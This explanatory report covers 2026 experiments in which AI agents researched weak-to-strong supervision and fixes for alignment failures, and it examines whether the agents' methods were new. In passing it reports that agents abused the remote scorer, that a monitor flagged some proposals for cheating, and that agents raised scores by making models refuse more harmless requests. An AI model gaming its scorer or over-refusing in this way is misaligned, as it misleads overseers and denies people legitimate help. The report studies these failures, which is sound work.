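# Automated Weak-to-Strong Research Agents: Can They Find Ideas Humans Have Not Considered, and How Can Their Results Be Checked?

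## Weak-to-strong supervision and why it can be handed to research agents

Weak-to-strong supervision is the problem of training a strong AI model using only labels or feedback from a weaker one. Researchers study it as a stand-in for a situation they expect to face, in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a team of AI agents had worked on the problem for five days and far outscored two human researchers. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to write code, run experiments, read the results and choose what to try next. Wen and colleagues call such an agent an automated alignment researcher (AAR) when it works on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

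A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict text. This training produces a base model, which has many abilities but does not reliably apply them to a given task. Developers therefore fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of examples. Each example usually comes with a label, the answer the model should learn to give. If the task is to pick the better of two chatbot replies, the label is A or B. Labels that are correct, or as close to correct as anyone can make them, are called true labels or ground truth.

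To see whether the training worked, researchers run the model on a test set of examples not used in training and measure its accuracy, the share it gets right. Held-out data are test data that the researcher, human or AI, also cannot see while developing a method. An out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ in kind from the training data, such as hard programming problems for a model trained on easy ones.

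### The experiment and its score

Much of today's training depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the first model then trains to produce answers the reward model rates highly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI paper first circulated in 2023, describes how this fails when a model writes a million lines of complicated code. A reviewer cannot reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. The reviewer's labels will contain mistakes, and a model that trains on them may learn those mistakes too.

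This is hard to study directly because where people cannot judge the answers, they also have no true labels to measure success against. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the human with a small model and using tasks where true labels exist. They first fine-tuned the small model, the weak teacher, on true labels and had it label new examples, which introduced some mistakes. They then fine-tuned a large base model, the student, on the teacher's labels alone. Finally, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the large model on true labels to measure how well it performs with perfect supervision, which they call the strong ceiling.

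The student's accuracy normally falls between the other two, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) states how far up it gets:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

If a teacher has 60% accuracy and the ceiling is 80%, the gap is 20 points. A student at 64.6% has closed 4.6 of those points, a PGR of 0.23, and a student at 79.4% has closed 19.4, a PGR of 0.97. The accuracies are invented, but Wen and colleagues report these PGRs for the human researchers and the agents, respectively.

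Dividing by the gap magnifies differences in accuracy, including those caused by measurement error. With a gap of 20 points, one point of accuracy equals 0.05 PGR. On a test of 1,000 questions, random variation in which questions are included gives an accuracy near 79% a standard error of about 1.3 points, or 0.06 PGR. Errors in the weak and ceiling accuracies also affect PGR. If the ceiling run came out slightly low, at 79%, the student at 79.4% would have a PGR of 1.02 and would appear to have beaten perfect supervision.

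Similar PGRs can represent very different gains in accuracy, depending on the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained the same 14-billion-parameter student on science questions with two different teachers. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) With a teacher at 64.7% and a ceiling of 93.4%, plain fine-tuning on the teacher's labels brought the student to 77.9%, a PGR of 0.46. With a better teacher, at 83.8%, the student reached 88.1%, a PGR of 0.45. The student gained 13 points over the first teacher but only 4 over the second, where each point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.10. PGR is negative when the student ends up worse than its teacher.

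### Methods from 2023 to 2026

A student can outperform its teacher even though training pushes it to reproduce the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues suggest that this is possible because the teacher does not have to supply any new ability. A large model that can write complicated code probably already represents internally whether a piece of code follows the instructions, so the weak labels only need to elicit that knowledge.

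They tested this on models from the GPT-4 family, using 22 language datasets, a set of chess puzzles and the preference data behind ChatGPT's reward models. Students beat their teachers in almost every setting. On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. Adding a confidence loss, a training term that strengthens the student's own confident predictions even where the teacher disagrees, raised that to nearly 80%. Results on chess were mixed. On the reward-modelling task, the closest of the three to real alignment work, students usually recovered only about 10%. The 2026 agents worked mainly on a reward-modelling task, in which a model judges which of two chat replies people prefer.

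Burns and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses in the analogy, both of which make the experiment easier than the problem it represents. First, future models will have trained on huge amounts of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a human would say, in which case they could reproduce human errors. The students in the experiment had no such practice at imitating small models. Second, the test tasks resemble material that was probably in the student's original training data, whereas a superhuman model's knowledge might be harder to draw out.

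Later work has partly explained the effect. According to Li and Cai's (2026) summary of the theory in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, a student adopts the teacher errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. They prove, for a simple class of learners, that a teacher's accuracy alone does not determine how well it teaches. In one of their examples, two groups of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the teachers' large errors. Unlabelled data cannot always distinguish these cases, so some true labels may be necessary, though often not many. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), large studies of model-to-model training have also found that adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminates the student's advantage.

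Several groups have become more selective about which weak labels they use. Lang and colleagues train the strong model to estimate whether it can already answer a question, and use the teacher's label only when it estimates that it cannot. This raised PGR on the science questions from 0.46 to 0.65 with the weaker teacher. In the same comparison, the confidence loss from 2023 left the student worse than its teacher on a reading-comprehension dataset (PGR −0.11), so a method that helps with one dataset and pair of models may hurt with another.

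Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, filter the labels differently. They train a small network to estimate from the teacher's internal activations whether each label is right, then keep only the labels it rates highest. On general-knowledge questions, the resulting students were statistically indistinguishable from students trained on true labels in five of eight settings, and better in one. The method first needs true labels from a related dataset.

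Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure success by what they call recovery, which differs from PGR in that it starts from the untrained student's accuracy instead of the teacher's. In one of their settings, the teacher scores 43.1% and the student scores 73.8% before any training. Plain training on weak labels raises the student to 74.7%, and training on true labels raises it to 81.2%. They report a recovery of 12% for plain training, but the PGR from the same numbers would be 0.83, because the untrained student had already covered most of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A high PGR can therefore be due in large part to what the student could do before training, so it helps to know the untrained student's score when interpreting any PGR.

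*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) does without the teacher and has a model label the examples itself. The algorithm starts from a handful of random labels and searches for a complete set in which the model can predict each label from all the others, subject to simple rules such as "two different answers cannot both be true". Fine-tuning on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning on true labels on a test of common misconceptions and a test of checking school mathematics. The method did no better than guessing when the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, because that preference was unrelated to what the model had learned about good poems.

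That failure was by design, but similar ones occur on more natural data. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) includes a test in which models label political statements from the LIAR dataset as true or false. With all but one of the methods, the labels matched political leaning better than they matched the facts. The good results above may depend on test sets where the right concept is also the most conspicuous one.

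The motive for this research has also widened. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, mainly want to save computing. They run reinforcement learning on a small model, which takes less computing, measure which responses became more or less likely, and use that change as a reward for a larger model. One of their larger models initially scored 56.7% on a mathematics contest. Copying the small model's behaviour lowered its score to roughly 50%, while transferring only the change raised it to 63.1%.

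### Why agents can work on it

A research task is outcome-gradable if a program can score its success from the result alone. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) use the word "crisp" for nearly the same category. Experts agree on the right answer to a crisp task and can verify it, as with a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment. The paper contrasts these with fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, which have no clear criteria for success and on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are also hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement about them is systematically wrong.

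Alignment has more than its share of fuzzy tasks. Researchers can make a model better at programming by training it, running a benchmark, adjusting the training and repeating, but they cannot safely find out whether a model will do harm after deployment by deploying it and waiting. As Bowkis and colleagues explain, alignment researchers have to measure something else, such as honesty in a test or the behaviour of a weaker and safer model. They then have to judge how much the result tells them about harm after deployment, and no program can score that judgement.

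Weak-to-strong supervision can be handed to research agents because each proposed method can be scored with a single number, PGR. The experiment is an analogy for people supervising a superhuman system, but here the experimenters know the true labels and hide them from the student and from whoever is designing the method. An agent can therefore change the method, keep the change if PGR rises, and repeat. Wen and colleagues kept each round short by choosing a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion, so that each fine-tuning run takes less than two hours, and a remote server returns the score. Whether a method that scores well would help people supervise a superhuman system is a separate and fuzzier question.

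Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's own summary of the work, says that the team picked a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" and that most alignment problems are less neat. The team also chose it because, if agents found weak-to-strong methods that work across many subjects, developers might use those methods to train agents to evaluate fuzzier research. Anthropic has since built scores for other alignment problems too, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but weak-to-strong supervision remains an unusually clean case.

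Wen and colleagues draw two claims from their experiment that need to be examined separately. The first is that agents "could discover ideas that humans would not have considered". PGR cannot test this claim, because a familiar method and a new one can earn the same score. Testing it requires comparing the agents' ideas with what people have tried or would be likely to try. The second claim is that someone still has to verify whether the ideas and results are sound, meaning that the method does what its score suggests and that the reasons given for it are correct. Wen and colleagues raise both claims under the heading "alien science", a name for research that humans can no longer readily understand or verify, and they expect such ideas eventually if developers reward agents for outcomes alone.

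Whether the agents are useful is a third question, separate from the other two. An agent that cheaply reruns well-known ideas could save a laboratory months without producing anything new. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's commercial models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. This is a disappointing result for the method's usefulness at that scale, but it doesn't show whether the idea was new or whether the original result on the small models was sound.

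## The two main experiments of 2026

Anthropic published two large experiments with automated alignment researchers in 2026. In April, Wen and colleagues reported on nine agents that worked on weak-to-strong supervision. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported on agents that tried to correct ten faults in AI models, including deception and sycophancy. The second experiment closed some of the loopholes that agents had found in the first.

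### Nine agents and one score

The nine agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each working in its own sandbox, an isolated environment where it could run code. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base and the teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, both Alibaba models that anyone can download. This pair trained quickly and left a wide performance gap to close. The teacher also did better than guessing, so its labels carried some information.

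Wen and colleagues prepared chat, maths and coding datasets in which each question had two possible answers. The chat data consisted of pairs of replies, while the maths and coding data asked the model to judge whether a solution was correct. Each dataset had an ordinary test set and an out-of-distribution one, which used preference comparisons from other collections for chat, contest problems for maths, and harder programming problems for coding. The agents hill-climbed only on the chat data. The team kept maths and coding for transfer tests because agents working on those tasks found ways to get the answers without using the weak teacher or the student's own knowledge.

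The agents had helper code for training and running models, working versions of several known methods, a shared forum for findings and a shared store for code. The sandboxes contained no true labels. To score an idea, an agent trained a student, collected its predictions on the test questions and sent them to a remote server, which returned the PGR. The number of submissions was unlimited. Wen and colleagues tried capping it, but the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and abused the scorer in the same ways. Only a very tight cap of around ten submissions in hundreds of hours suppressed the abuse.

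Each agent also received a short, deliberately vague research direction. One was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, in which a model labels the examples itself. Another was to change how much weight each training example gets.

Before the agents started, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The first trains the student on all the weak labels, and the second only on those the teacher is confident about. The third is unsupervised elicitation. The fourth, critic training, uses reinforcement learning to teach the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge. Their best PGR was 0.23. According to Anthropic's April summary, the agents reached 0.97 after "five further days". By then they had worked a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000 for model use and computing, or $22 per agent-hour. Another team of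 nine agents, given no directions, reached almost three times the human score.

### Was the human baseline fair?

The agents and the researchers worked under different conditions, most of which favoured the agents. The two researchers spent a week tuning existing methods to reach their score of 0.23, while the agents could also combine methods or invent new ones. The researchers might have scored higher with the same freedom. The agents also began where the researchers had stopped, with working code for the baselines.

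The agents also had far more working time. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800. They would have reached only 336 by working around the clock. The two efforts took similar calendar time and may have cost about the same. Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers in the August experiment $150 an hour, and at that rate $18,000 buys 120 hours of work. This leaves out the humans' computing costs, but it suggests that a laboratory would have got much more for its money from the agents, at least on this task.

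The agents could also check every idea against the test set. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made it a validation set, which is data used to choose between versions of a method. The highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck, so 0.97 is probably a little too high. But luck cannot explain most of the lead, because the best method also scored 0.94 on the maths data after the team adjusted only its settings.

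The agents worked without supervision, but people contributed to their score too. Wen and colleagues set the research directions, chose the problem, built the datasets, removed patterns that would have given the answers away, tuned the baselines and patched the environment when agents found ways around it. Clark (2026) understates this work in *Import AI 454*, which calls setting the research directions "the only meaningful role a human played in this research".

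A single human result after seven days also doesn't show how fast the researchers were still improving, which matters because the time limit can decide who wins. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that agents from 2024 and 2025 did better than human experts on AI research tasks when time was short and worse when it was long. The paper describes those tests as dated, and newer agents may keep improving for longer. Even so, measuring the researchers' progress repeatedly over several weeks would have been more informative than measuring it once.

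The best published human methods are a harder standard than a week of in-house work. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) used that standard on six machine-learning tasks, with 12 combinations of agent and set-up on each. Agents matched or beat the best human method in 10 of the 72 cases. Eight of those were on one task, GoEmotions, which involves labelling the emotions in online comments. On the other five tasks, agents succeeded in 2 of 60 cases. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, built their own chat test, so other groups had not had years to improve on the best human result.

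The April result is good evidence that agents can far outperform a short, competent human effort when they have a reliable score to optimize, but much weaker evidence that they would beat a determined group of specialists.

### Ten alignment failures

The August experiment tested whether agents could do the same with faults that developers want to remove from their models. Chen and colleagues chose ten of these faults and paired each with a small open model that had plenty of room to improve.

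| Failure | Behaviour to reduce | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief instead of keeping to the truth | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request that comes in a disguise | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
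| Deception | Contradicting its own belief under pressure | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source provided does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Writing differently about people according to their demographic group | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Disclosing or using someone's private details in an inappropriate setting | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Gaming a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
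| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B |

For each failure, four "librarian" agents first wrote a survey of earlier methods. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped rising. In each round, an agent read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, searched the web and ranked a few candidate methods. It described its choice in a short paper before seeing any results from that method. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model, and the result went to a shared forum.

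In April, the agents submitted predictions for individual test questions. In this experiment, they submitted the trained model and never saw the test questions, which made it much harder to extract answers from the scorer. The monitor rejected any method that used benchmark data. It also rejected training data from Claude or any larger model, because the agents could otherwise have raised the scores by training the small model to copy Claude's good behaviour.

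Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (score − untrained model's score) / (perfect score − untrained model's score)

The closed share resembles PGR, but its scale runs from the untrained model's score to a perfect score instead of from the weak teacher's score to the strong ceiling, so a PGR of 0.97 and a closed share of 0.82 are not directly comparable.

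The team combined the closed shares from n benchmarks by taking their geometric mean, which is the nth root of their product. An agent could do well on an ordinary average by concentrating on the easiest benchmark, but the geometric mean gives a score of zero if a method leaves any benchmark at or below its starting point. For example, closed shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, while shares of 0.5 on all three benchmarks give 0.5 either way.

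The effect is visible in a sycophancy run where the team allowed only the simplest kind of fine-tuning. The winning method closed 37% of the gap on one benchmark but 1.1% on another, and its overall score was 4.5%. The team also ran agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark to see what would happen without this pressure. The agents' best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third.

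In the main experiment, scores rose for all ten failures. According to Anthropic's August summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, with the lowest figure for sycophancy. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and a monitor flagged 2.4% of them for cheating. The best methods outscored the proposals of 28 human researchers, who could not test and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues point out that each of these methods is the best of roughly 150 that were scored, so its score is biased upwards, as in April.

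Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use. Running five agents for 48 hours on each of ten failures would take 2,400 agent-hours and cost about $9,600, excluding GPUs.

### What the capability check could detect

A model can become safer by becoming less useful, for example by refusing every request. Chen and colleagues therefore tested each trained model on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school maths problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions. They disqualified a method if the 95% confidence interval for any of these scores lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

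The check uses so few questions that the intervals are wide, and it could miss a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The method against reward hacking also lost 10 points on school maths. Chen and colleagues say in their appendix that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

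The public descriptions were less careful. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The blog version of the paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, says the reported methods preserve general capability, while the version with the narrower title says they "largely" preserve it. "Largely" fits the data better. A 10-point drop in instruction-following would matter to anyone using the model, though a test of this size cannot establish that the drop is real.

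### Workflow and sharing

Wen and colleagues found that their agents did better with no prescribed steps than with a fixed workflow, which they had expected to help. The workflow was a cycle of proposing ideas, planning, writing code, running a small test, training in full and analysing the results. Some ideas depend on an assumption that agents can test with little compute. Agents following the workflow went on to full training without testing that assumption, whereas agents without a workflow usually tested it first.

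Agents also did much worse when given a list of specific ideas than when given vague directions. The team had Claude write a large pool of ideas in advance. Many were variations on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own predictions, and many that sounded principled did not work. An agent that chose its next step as results came in could drop a weak idea early, but an agent with a list still used compute on it.

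The team makes a similar case against evolutionary search, in which a program keeps and mutates ideas according to their scores alone. If a promising method scores badly once because its training became unstable, an evolutionary search may abandon the whole approach, but an agent can read the training log, correct the settings and run the method again.

These lessons come from development runs, and Wen and colleagues did not confirm them at full scale. The August experiment also gives some reason for caution about the first lesson. Its agents had to follow a fairly rigid cycle, writing a proposal and getting it approved before every training run, and they still improved on all ten failures. Chen and colleagues wanted the written proposals so that people could follow and check the work. They did not measure whether the cycle lowered the scores, and Opus 4.8 may cope with a fixed routine better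 than Opus 4.6 did.

Wen and colleagues also compared three ways for agents to share findings. The first was a database that agents searched by keyword. The second was a remote search tool meant for more flexible questions, but the agents typed keywords into it too. The third, which gave the best results, copied every finding into each agent's sandbox, where the agent could browse the files and come across results it would not have known to search for.

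Chen and colleagues tested the value of sharing more directly by removing the forum and leaderboard from a sycophancy run. The best score after 150 methods fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. But they ran each version only once, and they say that repeat runs of the same version differ by more than this drop. Another result shows how noisy the comparison is, since agents with a saved literature review but no internet access scored 29.4%, higher than agents with the full set of tools.

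In *Athanor* (2026), a later system, four agents trained a base model until it matched its developer's own instruction-following version, and every new best result after hour 21 combined the training of several agents. The agents clearly used one another's work, although the campaign had no isolated team to compare them with. Sharing probably helps, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Larger models and the Opus 4.8 trial

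Correcting one failure can make another worse. Each of the main August runs measured only one failure, so they would not have shown this. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two larger experiments that scored ten kinds of harmful behaviour together. They used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents difficult conversations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model grades the responses. In one experiment, twelve agents with eight GPUs each worked for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters. In the other, another twelve did the same with a 72-billion-parameter model. Each experiment used about 16,000 GPU-hours.

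The ordinary geometric mean was too strict here. The untrained models already behaved well on most of the ten measures, so a method could easily leave one of them unchanged and score zero overall. The team instead took the geometric mean of only the measures that improved, then multiplied it by the share of measures that had improved. A method scores 20 if it closes 20% of the gap on all ten measures or 40% on only five.

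They also rejected models that produced gibberish, got significantly worse on any one measure, showed more signs of recognising the test, or refused more harmless requests. The last rule had the largest effect. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted method scored 21.6 and the best rejected method scored 48.0. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections. The best accepted method only just met the limit on refusals, so refusing more was an easy way to gain points, and the agents did this as much as the rules allowed. On the larger model, the best accepted method scored 38.7.

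Chen and colleagues then tried a version of the task closer to one AI developers may soon face, in which a current model helps align a stronger successor. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early saved version (checkpoint) of Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had received some initial training with alignment-relevant data but not most of Anthropic's production alignment training. To keep each attempt quick, the team fixed the training method and let Sonnet 5 change only the training data.

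Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The winning solution used around 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public datasets, and it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

The dataset is strikingly small. By comparison, Tülu 3, a published recipe for training open models, uses roughly 300,000 preference pairs. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, which implies a production dataset of some 36 million examples if that figure counts examples. The comparison favors Sonnet 5 because production training has to cover much more than ten failures. Sonnet 5 also chose its winning solution using the same audit that produced the 65%, so some of that score may be specific to the audit.

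The trial also differs from weak-to-strong supervision in the sense used in April. Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than the strong model, scoring 156 against 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability. Sonnet 5 designed the training data, but the strong model did not learn from Sonnet 5's judgements about which answers were right. The trial is therefore evidence that a slightly weaker model can do useful alignment research on a stronger one. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers commonly use to make a model more capable.

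## What it means for an idea to be one humans had not considered

Wen and colleagues say that agents could discover ideas humans would not have considered. "Not considered" can mean at least four things. The idea may not appear in any publication. Experts may have thought of it and expected it to fail. It may be unlikely to occur to people who work in the field. Or people may be unable to understand it even after an agent has written it down. An idea can be new in only some of these senses, so each sense needs its own evidence.

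### How the four senses come apart

Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and for decades most geologists thought he was wrong. Later evidence supported him and overturned expert opinion, but the idea was already in print. Conversely, running a standard method on a particular dataset for the first time is unpublished work, but almost anyone in the field could suggest it.

Much of Wen and colleagues' evidence concerns what experts expected. They report that the agents succeeded in many research directions that the team had thought would fail. But someone who expects a direction to fail has already considered it. The team also doesn't list the directions it doubted or give predictions recorded in advance, so it is hard to tell how surprising the successes were.

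Humans can understand all of the methods so far. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have spent coming up with them. They describe most of the ideas as simple and intuitive but call a few "alien", giving a method named Overlap Density as an example.

The word "alien" causes some confusion here because it is used in two senses. Anthropic warns about "alien science", meaning work that people can no longer follow. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, use a similar phrase for plausible ideas that researchers are unlikely to propose, which they say may look obvious in hindsight. An idea that looks obvious in hindsight is nearly the opposite of one that people can't follow.

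### Four methods and their ancestry

Wen and colleagues published step-by-step outlines of five methods, including Overlap Density. All five work on the chat data, for which the weak teacher gives a probability that the first reply in each pair is better.

The simplest is MDL Curriculum, with a PGR of 0.68. It ranks the examples by the teacher's confidence and trains the student for two passes over the more confident half. It then continues training with three passes over all the data, at half the learning rate, so that each example changes the model less. This is meant to help the student learn reliable patterns before it trains on the noisier labels.

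MDL stands for minimum description length, a principle that *Compositional Objectives* (2026) traces to Rissanen in 1978. It favours the explanation that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the explanation and whatever it leaves unexplained. MDL Curriculum assumes that the labels the teacher is sure about are the ones that follow a simple pattern, without ever calculating a description length. In practice, it is a form of curriculum learning, a long-established method that starts with easier examples. Its first phase is nearly the same as one of the human baselines, which trains only on confident labels, so a small extension of a known method apparently came close to tripling the best human score of 0.23.

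EM Posterior (0.78) estimates where the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels. It first asks the strong base model which reply is better, using several differently worded prompts and both orders of the replies. The average answer serves as a prior, or starting estimate. The method then fits a statistical model of the teacher's errors, using features such as the teacher's confidence and whether the base model agrees with it. Bayes' rule combines the two:

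probability that A is better ∝ prior for A × probability of the teacher's label if A is better

As an invented example, suppose the prior for A is 0.8 and the teacher chooses B. The probability that A is better falls to 0.73 if the teacher is right 60% of the time on examples like this, and to 0.31 if it is right 90% of the time. The student trains on these corrected probabilities, the method uses the student's predictions to re-estimate the teacher's errors, and the cycle runs twice.

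Expectation-maximisation (EM) is an old name for this way of alternating between estimating hidden answers and estimating how reliable the evidence is. Dawid and Skene used it in 1979 to estimate how often individual doctors were wrong when nobody knew the right answers. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has compared weak-to-strong training to Bayesian reasoning with a prior. The agents added a particular set of features and used a language model as the source of the prior. This method produced the inconclusive half-point gain on Claude Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues attribute the poor result to the prior, saying that the base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels.

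The highest-scoring of the five methods, at 0.93, combines contrast-consistent search (CCS) with an evolution strategy. CCS looks for a direction in a model's internal activations that separates true statements from false ones, without using labels. Collin Burns and others introduced it in 2022, before Burns's paper on weak-to-strong generalization. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The agents applied the same constraint to pairs of replies, since a reply that is better when it comes first should still be better when it comes second.

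They trained a small classifier, called a probe, on each layer of the strong model and kept the one that best fitted this constraint. The probe sorted the examples into two groups but didn't identify which group meant "the first reply is better", so they used the interpretation that agreed with the teacher more often. They then briefly fine-tuned the student, giving much more weight to examples where the probe and the teacher agreed than to the others.

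Next comes the evolution strategy, a type of search that dates from the 1960s. It makes a small random change to the student's parameters, tries the opposite change too, and moves towards whichever scores better. The score comes from 200 training examples and uses no labels. For each example, let p₁ be the student's probability that the first reply is better, and p₂ the same probability after the replies swap places:

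fitness = (1 − |p₁ − (1 − p₂)|) × |2p₁ − 1|

The first factor measures consistency and the second measures confidence. A student that gives the same reply 90% probability in both orders scores 0.8, while one that gives 90% to whichever reply comes first scores 0.16. A student that always prefers the longer reply could also score very well, so the method depends on the earlier steps to get the student's preferences roughly right. The method repeats the whole process with 16 random seeds and combines the predictions after dropping the most extreme ones.

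People may have pointed the agents towards this combination. One starting direction included unsupervised elicitation, and CCS is a well-known method of that kind. According to Anthropic, another agent received a suggestion to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. The agents may still have worked out the details themselves.

Epiplexity (0.62) takes its name from a recent paper, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, January 2026), which introduced the term for the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. A photograph with its pixels shuffled has plenty of information in the usual sense, but almost none of it is learnable. According to *Compositional Objectives*, the formal definition uses minimum description length with a limit on computing time, so this method has the same basis as MDL Curriculum.

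The agents' version first splits the training data in half. It trains a model on each half and uses that model to label the other half, so every example gets a new label from a model that never saw its original one. Another training run then records each example's loss, a measure of how wrong the model's prediction is, the first and last time the model sees it. The method treats a large drop in loss as a sign of something learnable and a small drop as a sign of noise. It keeps the labels of the 60% of examples with the largest drops and moves the rest towards 0.5, which expresses no preference, moving those with the smallest drops furthest.

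Finzi and colleagues' rough estimate of epiplexity is the area under the loss curve above the final loss, while the agents use the drop in loss. If a model's loss goes 5, 1, 1, 1 over four steps, both the drop and the area are 4. If it goes 5, 4, 3, 1, the drop is still 4 but the area is 9. Finzi and colleagues also measure whole datasets, while the agents measure single examples. An example that the student already gets right on first encounter will show almost no drop, so the agents' method would treat it as noise.

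The agents' use of epiplexity may therefore be new, although human researchers were pursuing it too. *Compositional Objectives* credits Zhang and Levin with work, also from 2026, that turned an approximation of epiplexity into something a model can train on. The agents could not plausibly have invented the word independently. Finzi and colleagues' paper appeared only three months before Wen and colleagues' report, so the term had little time to reach Claude through training. The agents more likely got it from their instructions or from material they could look up during the run.

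### Overlap Density and the 2024 paper

The method that Wen and colleagues call alien is Overlap Density, which has a PGR of 0.75. But Shin, Cooper and Sala had already introduced a concept of the same name for the same problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* in December 2024.

Overlap density is the share of examples in a dataset that contain both an easy pattern, which the weak teacher and the strong student can both use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. These examples are called overlap points. Suppose some bad replies contain spelling mistakes and others contain subtle errors of logic. The teacher can spot the spelling mistakes, so it labels those replies correctly. If some of them also contain errors of logic, the student can learn the harder pattern from the correct labels. It can then judge well-spelled replies that the teacher gets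 wrong.

Nobody can directly see which examples contain both the easy and the hard pattern, so Shin and colleagues estimate this in two steps. They first separate out the examples on which the teacher has low confidence, since these probably contain only the hard pattern. They then compare each remaining example with those in that group, using the inner product of the two examples' numerical representations. A high value suggests that the remaining example contains both patterns. In both steps, an algorithm sets the threshold at a natural break in the scores. Another algorithm uses the results to choose which of several data sources to draw more examples from.

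The agents' method scores each example on four signals taken from the strong model's representations and the teacher's confidence. It checks whether a simple classifier can predict the teacher's label from the representation, whether similar examples have the same label, how closely packed those similar examples are, and whether the teacher's confidence is moderate. It then adds the weighted signals into one score, keeps the top-scoring half of the examples and fine-tunes the student on them.

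| | Shin and colleagues | The agents' method |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "density" | Share of examples that contain both patterns | How close an example is to its neighbours, one of four signals |
| Teacher's confidence | Low confidence marks hard-only examples | Confidence near 89% scores highest |
| Strong model's representations | Not required; the method compares examples with the hard-only group | Used to test whether the teacher's labels fit the model's own groupings |
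| Selection | Thresholds at natural breaks, then a choice between data sources | Top half of one dataset, balanced between the two labels |

The procedures share a name and a purpose but hardly any steps. The agents' method never identifies hard-only examples, which Shin and colleagues need for their second step. An example with only an easy pattern could also score well on the agents' first three signals, because its label is predictable and its neighbours probably share it. The preference for moderate confidence might exclude some of these examples, since the outline treats very high confidence as a sign of a shortcut, but it is a much less direct test for overlap than Shin and colleagues' test.

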